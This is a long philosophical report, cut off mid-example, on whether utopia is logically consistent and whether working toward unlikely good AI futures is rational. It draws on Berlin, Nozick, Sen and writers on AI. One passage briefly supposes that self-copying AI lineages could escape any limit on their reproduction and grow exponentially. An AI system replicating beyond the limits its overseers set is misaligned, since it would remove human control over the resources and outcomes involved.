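# Is Utopia Logically Consistent, and Is It Rational to Work for Unlikely Good Outcomes from AI?

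## What utopia, possibility and expected value mean

A utopia is an imagined society that is as good as a society can be, or close to it. People have long disputed whether anyone should work for such a society, and they often confuse two doubts about it. Some critics hold that utopia cannot exist because its description contradicts itself. Others hold only that it probably will not exist, because people are too selfish, the task is too hard, or something will go wrong on the way. Sidorsky (1992) distinguishes the claim that a perfect society makes sense in theory but is out of reach in practice from the claim that the idea makes no sense, since a perfect society would have to combine values that exclude one another. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made the second, stronger claim in the 1988 essay *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, which calls the perfect whole "conceptually incoherent".

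Whether utopia is impossible or just unlikely matters to someone deciding whether to work for it. If the description contradicts itself, no society could match it, and trying to bring one about is pointless, though the work might have useful by-products. If utopia is only unlikely, that alone doesn't show whether the work is worthwhile. A laboratory screening drug candidates expects most of them to fail, but it screens them anyway because one success would pay for the rest.

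Advanced AI has revived interest in utopia. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) arrived safely and human labour became obsolete. Cave (2026) argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. The heads of AI companies have published their own visions. Axios' *Shield your eyes* (2025) collected and rated these with some suspicion, remarking that an industry that needs hundreds of billions of dollars may have to promise paradise.

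### Three things called utopia

The word covers at least three ideas, and an objection that is fatal to one of them may leave the others alone.

*Perfect harmony* is a society in which every genuine value is fully realised at once. Genuine values are things worth having, such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy, and not whims or cruelties. Suppose a pupil misses a teacher's strict deadline while nursing a sick parent. Justice to the pupils who handed their work in on time seems to require a penalty, while mercy seems to require waiving it. Perfect harmony would require a decision that is both wholly just and wholly merciful. Across a whole society, every decision would have to satisfy every genuine value in full.

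A *solved world* is Bostrom's term for a future in which technology can meet almost every practical need and human effort is no longer necessary. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental" and adds that human nature would become malleable. A world can fit this definition even if its people are not just, kind or even happy. It goes well beyond most older utopias, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's book describes as "shallow" because scarcity, sickness and death remain, though the government shares things out fairly and everyone has good free health care. The closest everyday example is a very rich person with a full household staff, who bakes bread only because they like baking, since the cook would make a better loaf. In a solved world, everyone would be in roughly that position, with machines doing the work of the staff as well as science, medicine and government.

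A *near-best future* is a more modest and more technical idea than utopia. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define it relative to a best feasible future, the one humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. They place that future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which leaves about one chance in 10,000 of doing better. A near-best future, which they also call a "eutopia", has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. Similarly, a home cook's dinner is near-best if it is at least nine-tenths as good as the best that cook could make in an ordinary kitchen on a very good night, even if the potatoes are a little salty. A near-best future may also contain flaws, and it may have given up some real goods to get others.

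Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure how good futures are, with near-term extinction as the zero point. By their definition, a eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if and only if a 50–50 gamble between the eutopia and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. Similarly, a future has 90% of the value of the best feasible one if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction. They concede that some reasonable moral views do not allow such quantities at all.

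A near-best future is defined by comparison with other futures, so it is hard to see how it could be contradictory. As long as futures can be ranked and measured, some of them will come at or near the top. But the definition doesn't guarantee that those futures are good. If all of humanity's prospects were poor, the near-best future would be poor too. A near-best future could therefore be possible even if perfect harmony is a contradiction, and defending the first idea does not defend the second. Much of the argument over utopia goes wrong because critics and defenders are discussing different ideas.

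### Four grades of possibility

Like "utopia", "cannot" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten uses, including the claims that nobody can be both a bachelor and married, that nothing can travel faster than light, that one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, and that you cannot leave the palace because the doors are locked. All four could be true for quite different reasons. Four grades of possibility are enough for thinking about utopia.

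A description is *logically consistent* if it contains no contradiction, even if what it describes is physically impossible or unlikely. A spaceship that overtakes a beam of light would break the laws of nature, but a novelist can describe its whole voyage without self-contradiction. A married bachelor is logically inconsistent, though the contradiction becomes explicit only when we replace "bachelor" with its meaning, "unmarried man". The alleged contradiction in utopia is similarly implicit. Berlin calls it a conceptual truth that some of the great goods cannot live together, so testing the claim means looking closely at what liberty, equality and the other goods consist in.

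The spaceship is not *physically possible*, which means compatible with the laws of nature. Many hopeless projects are physically possible. Southwood's *The feasibility issue* gives the example of one person eradicating poverty alone. No law of logic or physics forbids it, but nobody could do it.

In other words, it is not *feasible*. An outcome is feasible if it has a reasonable chance of coming about when the relevant people try to bring it about. Philosophers dispute the details, but the core idea is the chance of success given an attempt, which can change as tools improve. The encyclopedia explains that nobody can fly from London to New York in under an hour because planes that fast do not exist yet, so the flight could become feasible later. A solved world is probably in a similar position. No one could build it this year, but that is weak evidence about what people could build with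 much better machines.

Lastly, an outcome is *probable* if it is more likely than not to happen, taking into account what people will in fact choose to do. Southwood gives doing a chicken-dance in front of his boss as an example of something feasible but very improbable. He would succeed if he tried, but it is virtually certain that he won't try. Similarly, Australia could invade Tuvalu but will not. The probability that the Australian government will end recreational drug use is also close to zero, but in this case it's because the attempt would fail however hard the government tried.

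A would-be reformer therefore learns little from a low probability alone. It may be low because nobody is going to try, and persuading people to try could then raise it a great deal, or it may be low because trying does not work. Statements about AI often depend on this distinction without making it explicit. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that he strongly believes a positive future for humanity is possible, but that it likely requires the whole industry to depart from its "default path". In effect, he is saying that the outcome is feasible but not expected on the industry's current course.

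For outcomes that happen only if people work for them, each of the four grades is stricter than the one before. This doesn't hold for every outcome, since rain in Bergen tomorrow may be probable even though no one can bring it about.

People easily confuse these uses of "cannot" with one about evidence. If the evidence shows that Fred is innocent, one can say that Fred cannot be the killer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a claim about what the evidence rules out, not about how the world could have been. Similarly, "For all anyone knows, utopia may be contradictory" is a claim about evidence, and it is much weaker than "utopia is contradictory".

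### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate it with a coin toss in which you receive $10 for heads and pay $1 for tails. Taking the bet has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining it has an expected value of 0, so maximising expected value means taking the bet. Although no single toss pays $4.50, the figure is used to rank the options.

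The rule that people should choose the option with the highest expected value (decision theorists usually say "utility") is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the rational choice of means to an end, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The entry lists four major challenges to the rule: infinite or unbounded value, goods that have no common measure, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Utopia raises all four, so this report takes the rule as a natural starting point but does not treat it as settled.

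Suppose someone can either secure 5 units of value for certain or put the same effort into a project that yields 1,000 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

| Probability of success | Expected value of the project | Sure alternative | Option with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 × 1,000 = 0 | 5 | The sure 5 units |
| 0.001 | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 5 | The sure 5 units |
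| 0.1 | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | 5 | The project |

The project loses at a probability of 0.001 and at 0, but for different reasons. At 0.001, the result depends on the particular numbers. A prize of 10,000 units would raise the expected value to 10, and the project would win. Better odds could also reverse the result. With a prize of 1,000, the project draws level at a probability of 0.005 and wins above that. At probability 0, a larger prize makes no difference, since even a million units would have an expected value of 0 × 1,000,000 = 0. Hájek and Jackson call zero "the great leveler", and on their account even an infinite prize has an expected value of 0 at that probability.

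An impossible outcome adds nothing to expected value, however good it would be. If the outcome is only unlikely, we need to know how likely success is, how much it would be worth, and what the same effort would achieve elsewhere. At one chance in a thousand, the project above is a bad use of effort, so answering critics of utopia that it is "unlikely, not impossible" shows only that it might be worth working for. The opposite worry is that the expected value rule favors unlikely outcomes too readily, since for any probability above zero, a large enough prize beats any sure good. Philosophers call this thesis fanaticism.

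The example makes the project look better by assuming, for simplicity, that it would have no chance of success without this person's effort. If the probability of success were already 0.1 and the effort raised it to 0.101, the effort would add 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit of expected value, not 100.

An event can have probability 0 and still be possible. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a radium atom, which could decay at any moment. The probability is spread continuously over all those moments, so the probability that the atom decays at exactly noon is 0, even though it could decay then. In principle, then, someone could grant that utopia is possible and still give it probability 0. But this kind of zero comes from picking out a single point on a continuous scale. A near-best future covers a range, everything from 90% of the best feasible value upwards, so it is more like the atom decaying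 at some time between noon and one o'clock. If the problem applies to anything, it applies to a society that must reach the exact maximum of every value.

People may also be unsure whether a description is contradictory. An unproved mathematical conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but Hájek and Jackson hold that people without a proof should not give it a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because human reasoning is limited. The same seems right for utopia. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a certain ideal society is contradictory, and would give it a 5% chance if it is not. The overall probability is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so a prize of 1,000 units has an expected value of 10, which is still more than the sure 5. At 99% confidence, the expected value falls to 0.5, well below the sure 5. An argument that a contradiction is likely therefore counts against the project in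 proportion to its strength, but it ends the calculation only if it proves the contradiction.

Two questions remain. Which descriptions of utopia are really contradictory? If a description is consistent, how much effort, if any, does the chance of reaching that utopia justify?

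## Berlin's argument that a perfect society is a contradiction

Berlin put his argument that utopia contradicts itself most compactly in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address that The New York Review of Books published in March 1988. He was arguing against a hope he found in thinkers from Plato to Marx. In 1794, for example, the French philosopher Condorcet predicted from a prison cell a world that would be happy, free, just, virtuous and harmonious all at once.

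According to Berlin, these thinkers assumed that every genuine question has one true answer. Since truths cannot contradict one another, they concluded that the true answers about how to live must fit together in a single whole. But that does not follow. It may be true both that a year in Rome would be good for someone and that spending the same year in Oslo would be good for them. These truths are compatible, but nobody can spend the same year in both cities.

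Berlin did not number his premises, but the argument against the perfect society runs roughly like this:

1. There are several ultimate values, meaning ends that people pursue for their own sake.
2. Some of these values exclude each other by their meaning, so that fully realising one rules out fully realising another.
3. A perfect society would fully realise all of them.
4. Therefore the description of a perfect society is incoherent.

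Anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion, so the question is whether the premises are true. (Berlin also warned that believers in a perfect society will shed blood for it, but that is a practical objection and would matter even if the description were consistent.)

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Berlin supports with examples. Total liberty for the powerful and gifted is incompatible with the right of weaker people to a decent existence. Rigorous justice is incompatible with mercy, as when a pupil misses a deadline while nursing a sick parent. Spontaneity is marvellous, but it is incompatible with the capacity for careful planning, on which a society's welfare may depend.

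### Is there more than one ultimate value?

Value monists reject the first premise. They hold that there is only one ultimate value, such as well-being, and that liberty, knowledge and other goods are good only because they contribute to it. If that value is well-being, the perfect society is the one with the most well-being, and no other ultimate value can conflict with it. A perfect society might still be impossible if well-being could always go higher, because no society would have the most of it, just as there is no largest number.

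Pluralists reply that monism does not fit the experience of choosing. People who pick the better of two options often regret losing the other, which is odd if the better option contained more of the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes the philosopher Thomas Hurka's answer. Suppose you can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another. Even if pleasure is all that matters and you rightly choose the ten, you can reasonably regret that the first person gets nothing. Pluralists can say that they meant a different kind of regret, because by the monist's own standard nothing of moral importance is missing here.

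Monists also argue that their theory is simpler and explains more, since a list of values doesn't explain what makes each item a value. Patricia Marino responds that if there really are several values, an explanation that mentions several is better because it is true. Neither side has a decisive argument, so the first premise is plausible but unproved.

### Which conflicts are conceptual?

Berlin supported the second premise with both a logical claim and an empirical one. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he called it "a necessary, not a contingent, truth" that we cannot have everything. But the same lecture appeals to ordinary experience, in which people keep having to choose between ends that seem equally ultimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* attributes both claims to him. Experience can show that values do clash, but it can't show that they would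 clash in every society anyone could describe, so the empirical claim doesn't establish the logical one.

Berlin added that unless we have a guarantee of harmony in advance, we have no reason to suppose that all good things are reconcilable. That may be right, but lacking a reason to believe in harmony doesn't prove that it is impossible. Berlin (1996) was more careful in at least one later work, writing in *A Philosophical Self-Portrait* that *if* ultimate values are incompatible, nobody can conceive of a perfect world that combines them.

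To find out whether they are incompatible, we have to look at particular conflicts. Some come from scarcity or human psychology, and better technology might remove these. The first two examples below are also Berlin's.

| Conflict | Why it arises | Could technology end it? |
|---|---|---|
| An artist's masterpiece and the comfort of the artist's family | Money and time are short | Largely. A rich artist need not leave a family in squalor |
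| Truthfulness and kindness | Some truths hurt the people who hear them | Perhaps, but only by changing how people feel |
| Spontaneity and planning | Somebody has to plan, and nobody can plan an unplanned act | Partly. Machines could do the planning a society needs |
| Justice and mercy | Mercy means imposing less than strict justice demands | No, but it could make the occasions rarer |

Conflicts can also come from ignorance or irrationality. A couple may argue about whether to spend money on an expensive treatment for their child or on the child's education because they don't know the treatment is useless. Better information would end that argument without reconciling any values.

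Justice and mercy look like a better case for Berlin. If mercy means imposing less than justice demands, no single penalty can be both fully just and merciful. But the two would never conflict in a society where nobody did wrong or missed a deadline. Such a society fully realises mercy if that only requires showing mercy whenever a case calls for it. If it requires actual acts of mercy, the society needs some wrongdoers to forgive, and the conflict returns.

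Nagel (2001), in *Pluralism and Coherence*, distinguishes incompatible values from opposed ones. Two values are incompatible if people cannot in principle realise one without frustrating the other. A person can't live both a rural and an urban life, for example, and a society has only limited room for both tradition and social mobility. Two values are opposed if holding either one means condemning the other. In Berlin's original example, which he took from Machiavelli, Christians who value humility regard pagan pride and assertiveness as vices, and pagans regard Christian humility as a vice. Opposed values give the second premise its best support, because a society that fully realised both would be full of vice by the standards of each. Nagel thinks that people could perhaps soften all such oppositions into more tolerant values, but also that Berlin was right to regard some of them as irresolvable.

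Liberty and equality are harder to classify. Nagel suspects that Berlin would have called them merely incompatible. But total liberty can be contradictory on its own. If it includes the liberty to silence other people, Ann's liberty to silence Ben cannot coexist with Ben's liberty to speak. Few people would defend liberty in this sense as worth having, and the contradiction disappears if liberty is the freedom to do whatever leaves others equally free. Nagel reports that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly interpreted liberty and equality so that they do not conflict.

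Other arguments of this type depend on definitions too. Sidorsky compares Berlin's argument with one against an anarchist utopia in which love and reason have replaced all force. According to that argument, every society needs rules, and a rule presupposes a penalty for breaking it, so a society without penalties is a contradiction. Someone who thinks people can follow a shared rule without any threat of punishment will not be convinced.

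### Does harmony change the subject?

Berlin expected people to reply that values clash only in our world, and that a wiser society would harmonise them. He answered that people who say this do not mean what we mean by words like "justice" and "mercy". The inhabitants of the harmonious world might use the word "mercy", but they would be talking about something else.

Part of this is clearly right. Redefining "mercy" to mean exact punishment doesn't reconcile justice with mercy, just as calling a square "a circle" doesn't square the circle.

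However, the answer is circular as a proof of the second premise. Harmony requires new meanings only if the values conflict because of what they mean, which is what Berlin needs to show. Someone who doubts that they do can say that the wiser society understands liberty better than we do. People often revise their view of a thing while still talking about the same thing. "Atom" originally meant something indivisible, but physicists who discovered that atoms have parts did not conclude that they had been studying something else. Similarly, people who disagreed about whether women should vote had different conceptions of political equality, but they were arguing about the same value.

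A more useful test is whether the revised value leaves out anything worth having. In *Value Monism and its Consequences*, Barlow (2013) describes coherence perfectionism, whose supporters reinterpret or discard values until the remaining ones fit together. They might define liberty as the ability to choose one's ends rationally, and equality as everyone having that ability equally. Berlin objects that people also value simply being left alone, and that anyone who adopts this definition of liberty gives up that value while denying that anything has been lost.

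Bernard Williams, a philosopher and ally of Berlin's, says in *Conflicts of values* that we cannot conceive of a situation in which all conflict between values has gone and no value was lost on the way. On this version of the thesis, a society without conflict is conceivable only if it has given something up, which still rules out perfect harmony. Anyone who uses the argument against a particular reinterpretation of a value therefore has to show that the discarded part was worth having. Claiming only that the word has changed its meaning doesn't show this.

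### A high degree of every value

The third premise is that a perfect society would realise every value in full. This is true of perfect harmony by definition, but it's doubtful that many utopians want perfect harmony. Barlow calls the belief that all values can reach their maximum together "brute perfectionism", and finds it hard to think of any philosopher who holds it.

Even a society with as much as possible of every value might not be ideal, just as an orchestra doesn't perform best when every section plays as loudly as it can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that adding more of one value can fail to improve the whole, because the balance between values also matters.

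A small model shows how much room there is between having everything and having very little. Let *x* be the degree to which a society realises liberty and *y* the degree to which it realises equality, each on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Suppose that the two limit each other as follows:

x² + y² ≤ 1

Perfect harmony would be the point (1, 1), but no society can reach it because 1² + 1² = 2, which is more than 1. A society can still have a good deal of both values. It can have 1/√2 (about 0.71) of each, because ½ + ½ = 1, or 0.6 of one and 0.8 of the other, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

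The figure of 0.71 depends on the formula, which is only an illustration. If the limit were x + y ≤ 1, an even split would give only 0.5 of each. Adding more values could also lower the figure. If there were ten values and their squares could add up to no more than 1, an even split would give about 0.32 of each. Berlin's argument rules out a society in which every value is complete, but it doesn't establish how close a society could get. That depends on how severe the conflicts are and how many values they involve.

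Berlin accepted that compromise is possible. Tutor de Ureta (2019), in *Incompatibility, Incommensurability, and Rationality in Value Pluralism*, interprets Berlin's "incompatibility" to mean that two ends cannot be combined at their maximum level, which leaves room for combining them at lower levels. In the 1988 address, Berlin concedes that collisions "can be softened" and recommends balancing liberty with equality, and the full force of the law with mercy. He also cautions against dramatising the incompatibility of values, since people in different societies have agreed widely about right and wrong. He aims for an uneasy balance that prevents extreme suffering and keeps people out of situations where every choice is intolerable. Most utopians hope for much more than this, and his conceptual argument does not show that a society could achieve no more.

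### Several good societies and no single best one

A society is undominated if no available alternative has more of one value without having less of another. In the model, (0.5, 0.5) is dominated because (0.6, 0.6) is available and has more of both values. Every point on the curve x² + y² = 1 is undominated, since a society on the curve can gain liberty only by losing equality, and vice versa.

To pick the best point on the curve, we need to know how much liberty is worth in terms of equality. If they count equally and we add them up, the best point is the even split, with 0.71 of each. If liberty counts double, the best point moves to about 0.89 of liberty and 0.45 of equality. But suppose no weighting is correct because the two values lack a common measure. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, although Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, points out that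 they have used the word for several loosely related ideas. Incommensurability goes beyond the conflict in Berlin's second premise. Berlin and Williams (1994), in *Pluralism and Liberalism*, describe the stronger kind of conflict as one in which advancing one value means giving up some of another and there is also no common measure or ranking.

The main argument for incommensurability starts from cases where slightly improving one option doesn't make it better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So neither career is better, and they aren't equal either. The same reasoning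 applies to societies. If a freer society and a more equal one were exactly as good as each other, slightly better trains in the freer one would make it the better society, which is hard to believe.

Not everyone accepts this. Perhaps one career is better and the person just can't tell. If the problem is only ignorance, there could still be a single best society, although people might never be able to identify it. Or perhaps "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and there is no fact about which side of the line the case falls on. Chang herself thinks the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

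Things can be compared even if they lack a common measure. Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, criticised the political philosopher John Gray for treating things without a common measure as incomparable, and argued that things can be similar in value without being exactly equal. In the model, the curve also contains the point (1, 0), a society with complete liberty and no equality. This society is undominated, but people might reasonably judge it worse than the even split. Such comparisons could exclude the extremes and leave a range of good societies in the middle, none better than the others.

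This conclusion differs from saying that perfect harmony is incoherent, which would mean that no society could achieve it. If values are incommensurable, there may be several societies that each have no better available alternative. Choosing one of them may then be reasonable, even though it means losing what the others offered. Getting people to agree on the choice is a further problem, and economists have proved some discouraging theorems about it.

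Suppose a society starts at (0.6, 0.8) and moves to (0.75, 0.6), which has more liberty but less equality. It then moves to (0.55, 0.75), which reverses the trade. At each step, people might say the new society is no worse than the old one, but they end up with less of both values than they had at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same danger for someone who keeps switching between law and music. People can avoid it by comparing each new option with what they had before, as well as with what they have now.

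Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses Berlin's pluralism to argue against fixing an AI system's values in advance. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome and so ranks every pair of outcomes. If some values have no common measure, Spizzirri argues, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Engineers could keep a set of undominated options instead, but to act on one of them the system would need a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision each time. For example, a system that moderates online content has to balance free expression against users' safety, and no weighting resolves every case without sacrificing something that matters.

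Spizzirri thinks that a system that chooses arbitrarily among undominated options can no longer be called aligned with human values. That seems too strong, since a wise person would also have to choose arbitrarily if neither option were worse than the other. The argument works better against a system whose priorities nobody can revise, which is its actual target. Spizzirri accepts that every mind and government needs some specification of values, but objects to specifications that have stopped responding to the process they govern. Regular retraining doesn't solve this, because the system pursues a fixed target between updates. The argument is a reason to keep an AI's values open to revision, but it doesn't support the claim that a very good future with AI is contradictory.

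### Which utopia does the argument defeat?

Berlin's argument defeats only one of the three senses of utopia, perfect harmony. Perfect harmony by definition requires every genuine value in full, so it is contradictory if any two genuine values exclude each other. Opposed virtues, such as humility and proud self-assertion, probably do. The argument isn't a proof, because a defender of perfect harmony could still be a monist about value or deny that both virtues are genuine. But both replies save perfect harmony by reducing the number of values it has to contain.

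Berlin's argument does not apply to a solved world, because the definition of a solved world concerns what technology can do and whether human effort is necessary. A conflict between justice and mercy cannot make that definition inconsistent. Berlin did think that if people agreed on all their goals and had only technical problems left, their moral and spiritual imagination would have fallen silent. This criticizes what such a society would be like, and it presupposes that we can describe one.

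A near-best future also escapes the contradiction, but Moorhouse and MacAskill's 90% threshold works only if we can say how much better one future is than another. If liberty and equality are incommensurable, there may be no answer to whether the society at (0.89, 0.45) has 90% of the value of the one at (0.71, 0.71). People could still aim for a future that no feasible alternative beats. They could also recognise many failures without an exact measure. For example, a society at (0.3, 0.3) has less of both values than the one at (0.71, 0.71), so it is worse however we weigh them.

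## Conflicts between people's wishes and the impossibility theorems

Berlin's argument is about values, such as liberty and mercy. But people also picture utopia as a place where everyone gets everything they want, and that can be logically impossible even if all genuine values are compatible.

Suppose Ann and Ben both want to be the fastest runner in their village. Either wish could come true, but not both, since Ann would have to be faster than Ben and Ben faster than Ann. Technology can't help, because a drug that doubles everyone's speed leaves them in the same order.

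Being the fastest is a positional good, a good whose worth depends on others having less of it. A village can reduce the conflict by holding more contests, so that Ann wins at running and Ben at chess. This works only if they don't much mind which contest they win.

Wishes about other people's lives can conflict too. If Ann wants Ben to join her religion and Ben wants to stay out of it, one of them won't get their wish. Sometimes one person's wishes are enough to make satisfying everyone impossible. In *The framework for utopia*, Bader quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick on people who are dissatisfied unless somebody is. If Cal is such a person, Cal would be dissatisfied if everyone else were satisfied, so no society that includes Cal can satisfy everyone.

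These conflicts don't make perfect harmony contradictory, because the wish to beat a neighbour or control their life may not be a genuine value. They don't make a solved world contradictory either, because such a world doesn't have to grant every wish. Bostrom accepts that even perfect technology couldn't give everyone positional goods or control over other people.

Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* that Bostrom underrates these limits. If even one lineage of self-copying AI systems multiplies faster than it dies out, its numbers will grow exponentially, while the energy within its reach is finite. Someone who wants to turn a mountain into candy may then have to compete with thousands of superintelligences who want the mountain for something else. The competition might be friendly, but the world would not feel solved. This is a forecast,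 not a proof of contradiction, and it assumes that nobody can enforce a lasting limit on reproduction. Schwitzgebel guesses that nobody could, because a single lineage that escaped the limit would start growing exponentially again.

### Nozick's many utopias

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick concedes that the conditions people would like a utopia to meet are jointly inconsistent. He then asks what would make a world the best imaginable for each person living in it.

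Nozick answers with a thought experiment. You can imagine any world you would like to live in, including its inhabitants, and it will exist. But every rational inhabitant has the same power. They can stay or leave for a world they imagine, whose inhabitants can also leave. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would last. Nozick calls a world that some inhabitants are not free to leave an "east-berlin".

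The right to leave rules out many imaginable worlds. Suppose Ann imagines a kingdom in which she gets 8 units of good things and her subjects, Ben and Cal, get 1 each. If Ben and Cal could have 3 each in a world without her, they will leave, and Ann will have no subjects. In general, a world is stable only if no group within it would do better by going off on its own.

Ann might try to get round this by imagining subjects who want nothing more than to serve her. But Nozick does not let people describe a world in a way that, as far as they know, guarantees its inhabitants will want to live there.

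Nozick argues informally that worlds would compete for members, as firms compete for workers. Each person would receive what their presence is worth to the others, unless everyone in a world agreed on a different principle, such as equal shares. He admits he hasn't shown that any stable world exists. If a community of *n* people produced *n*² units of good things and shared them equally, each member would get *n* units, so people would always do better in a bigger community and would never stop moving. He also admits that a stable world needn't be good, because its members might all agree on an atrocious principle.

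Nozick thinks no single stable world could be the best for everybody, because people are too different. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, the baseball manager Casey Stengel, the Buddha and several dozen others, and asks readers to describe the society that would suit them all, including whether it would be urban or agricultural and whether it would have marriage, private property or religion. He finds it incredible that one set of answers would be best for all of them. His argument appeals to what people are like and is not a proof, so someone who thinks that human nature is much the same underneath could resist it.

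He has two further arguments that don't depend on the list. First, even people who share the same values may weigh them differently. In the earlier model of liberty and equality, Ann might choose the society at (0.8, 0.6) and Ben the one at (0.6, 0.8), and if both societies exist, neither has to give way. Second, even if one society were best for everyone, nobody would be clever enough to design it from scratch, so it would be more sensible to let people try many kinds of community and abandon those that turn out badly.

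Nozick concludes that "utopia will consist of utopias". He recommends a framework in which people are free to found, join and leave communities but may not force their own ideal on anyone else. He identifies this framework with a minimal state, which does little more than protect people against violence and theft and enforce their contracts. Bader doesn't think the argument shows that the state must be minimal, since many larger states also leave people room to experiment.

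Bader also concludes that the framework can, in principle, give everyone what they want for their own community, but can't give everyone what they want for other communities or for the framework itself. Missionaries want everyone to convert freely, but some people won't. Imperialists may run their own town by their own principles, but the framework stops them from conquering the next one. Because the test covers only institutions, the inhabitants of a utopia could still be miserable for other reasons.

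In the real world, unlike in the thought experiment, people can't create the neighbours they would like, so someone who wants to live among ten thousand Esperanto-speaking gardeners may not find enough of them. Moving is also expensive, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Bader points out that people who stay only because they can't afford to leave are not in utopia, even if their community never changes.

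### A separate universe for each person

In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further, proposing that a superintelligent AI give each person their own simulated universe and keep adjusting it to suit them. He divides aligning AI with human values into three tasks: finding out what each person values, merging the results, and building a system that acts on them. He wants to avoid merging because he considers it the hardest task, and probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests.

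The other inhabitants of such a universe could be characters with no consciousness, like the shopkeepers in a video game. In Nozick's thought experiment, Ann can't remain queen because her real subjects would leave. But characters without consciousness have no interests for her to harm, so she can be their queen for as long as she likes.

Ann and Ben are each alone in their separate simulated universes. Both can win every race there, which satisfies them if all they want is the experience of winning. But if Ann wants to be faster than Ben, the simulation doesn't give her that, even if she can't tell the difference. People who want a particular person to love them, or who want to cure actual patients, have the same problem. Yampolskiy suggests that technology could make users forget that they are in a simulation, to spare them the distress of believing that nobody else is real. They still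 wouldn't have what they wanted, but they wouldn't know it.

People could also share a universe if they agreed on values that satisfied them all. Yampolskiy accepts that a shared universe would suit each of them less well, and he recommends giving them a way to "divorce". Sharing a universe therefore brings back the conflicts between people's wishes.

Yampolskiy claims that the proposal is strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's wishes to go unmet. That seems too strong, because someone who wants real friends wishes nobody ill but could still be worse off. He leaves open how living in a "fake" world would affect people's well-being. The universes would also run on physical computers, and somebody would have to protect the computers from sabotage and divide the available resources between the universes. If Ann and Ben each wanted the larger share, their wishes would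 conflict again.

### Two readers and one book

Most people will continue to share a world, so they need a way to turn their wishes into one decision. Economists and philosophers have proved that several attractive requirements on such decisions cannot all be met at once.

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) starts from choices such as whether to have pink or white walls, or to sleep on one's back or belly. Surely people should decide such things for themselves, even if a majority would prefer otherwise. Sen shows that even a very small amount of this personal liberty can conflict with respecting unanimous wishes.

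His example involves two people, whom economists call the Prude and the Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Prude | Nobody reads it | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it |
| The Lewd | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The Prude would hate reading the book but would rather read it than let it corrupt the Lewd. The Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from the thought of the Prude having to read it.

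If the choice is between the Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, liberty seems to leave the matter to the Prude, who would rather not read it, so it is better that nobody does. If the choice is between the Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, the matter is up to the Lewd, who would rather read it, so it is better that the Lewd does. But both of them would rather have the Prude read it than have the Lewd read it. So whichever outcome society picks, another is better: the Prude reading it is better than the Lewd reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than the Prude reading it.

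The theorem generalises this. Sen proved that no rule for making social choices can meet all three of these conditions and always leave at least one option unbeaten:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everybody prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- *Minimal liberalism*: at least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes that they alone get to rank for society.

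Wishes about other people cause the cycle. If the Prude cared only about not reading the book himself, and the Lewd cared only about reading it himself, the Lewd reading it would beat both alternatives and there would be no cycle. This agrees with Bader's conclusion that people's wishes about their own communities can all come true, but their wishes about other people's communities can't all come true.

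Philosophers have tried to limit one condition or another. One reply, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, is that unanimous wishes should help decide which rights people have but should not override those rights case by case. The Lewd would then read the book, although both would have preferred the Prude to read it. They could also agree that the Prude will read the book and the Lewd will not, but someone would have to check that the Prude actually read it.

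### Arrow's theorem

Sen's paradox needs individual rights to get started. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, had already proved a theorem that doesn't. Suppose three people rank a free society, an equal one and a traditional one:

- Ann: free, equal, traditional
- Ben: equal, traditional, free
- Cal: traditional, free, equal

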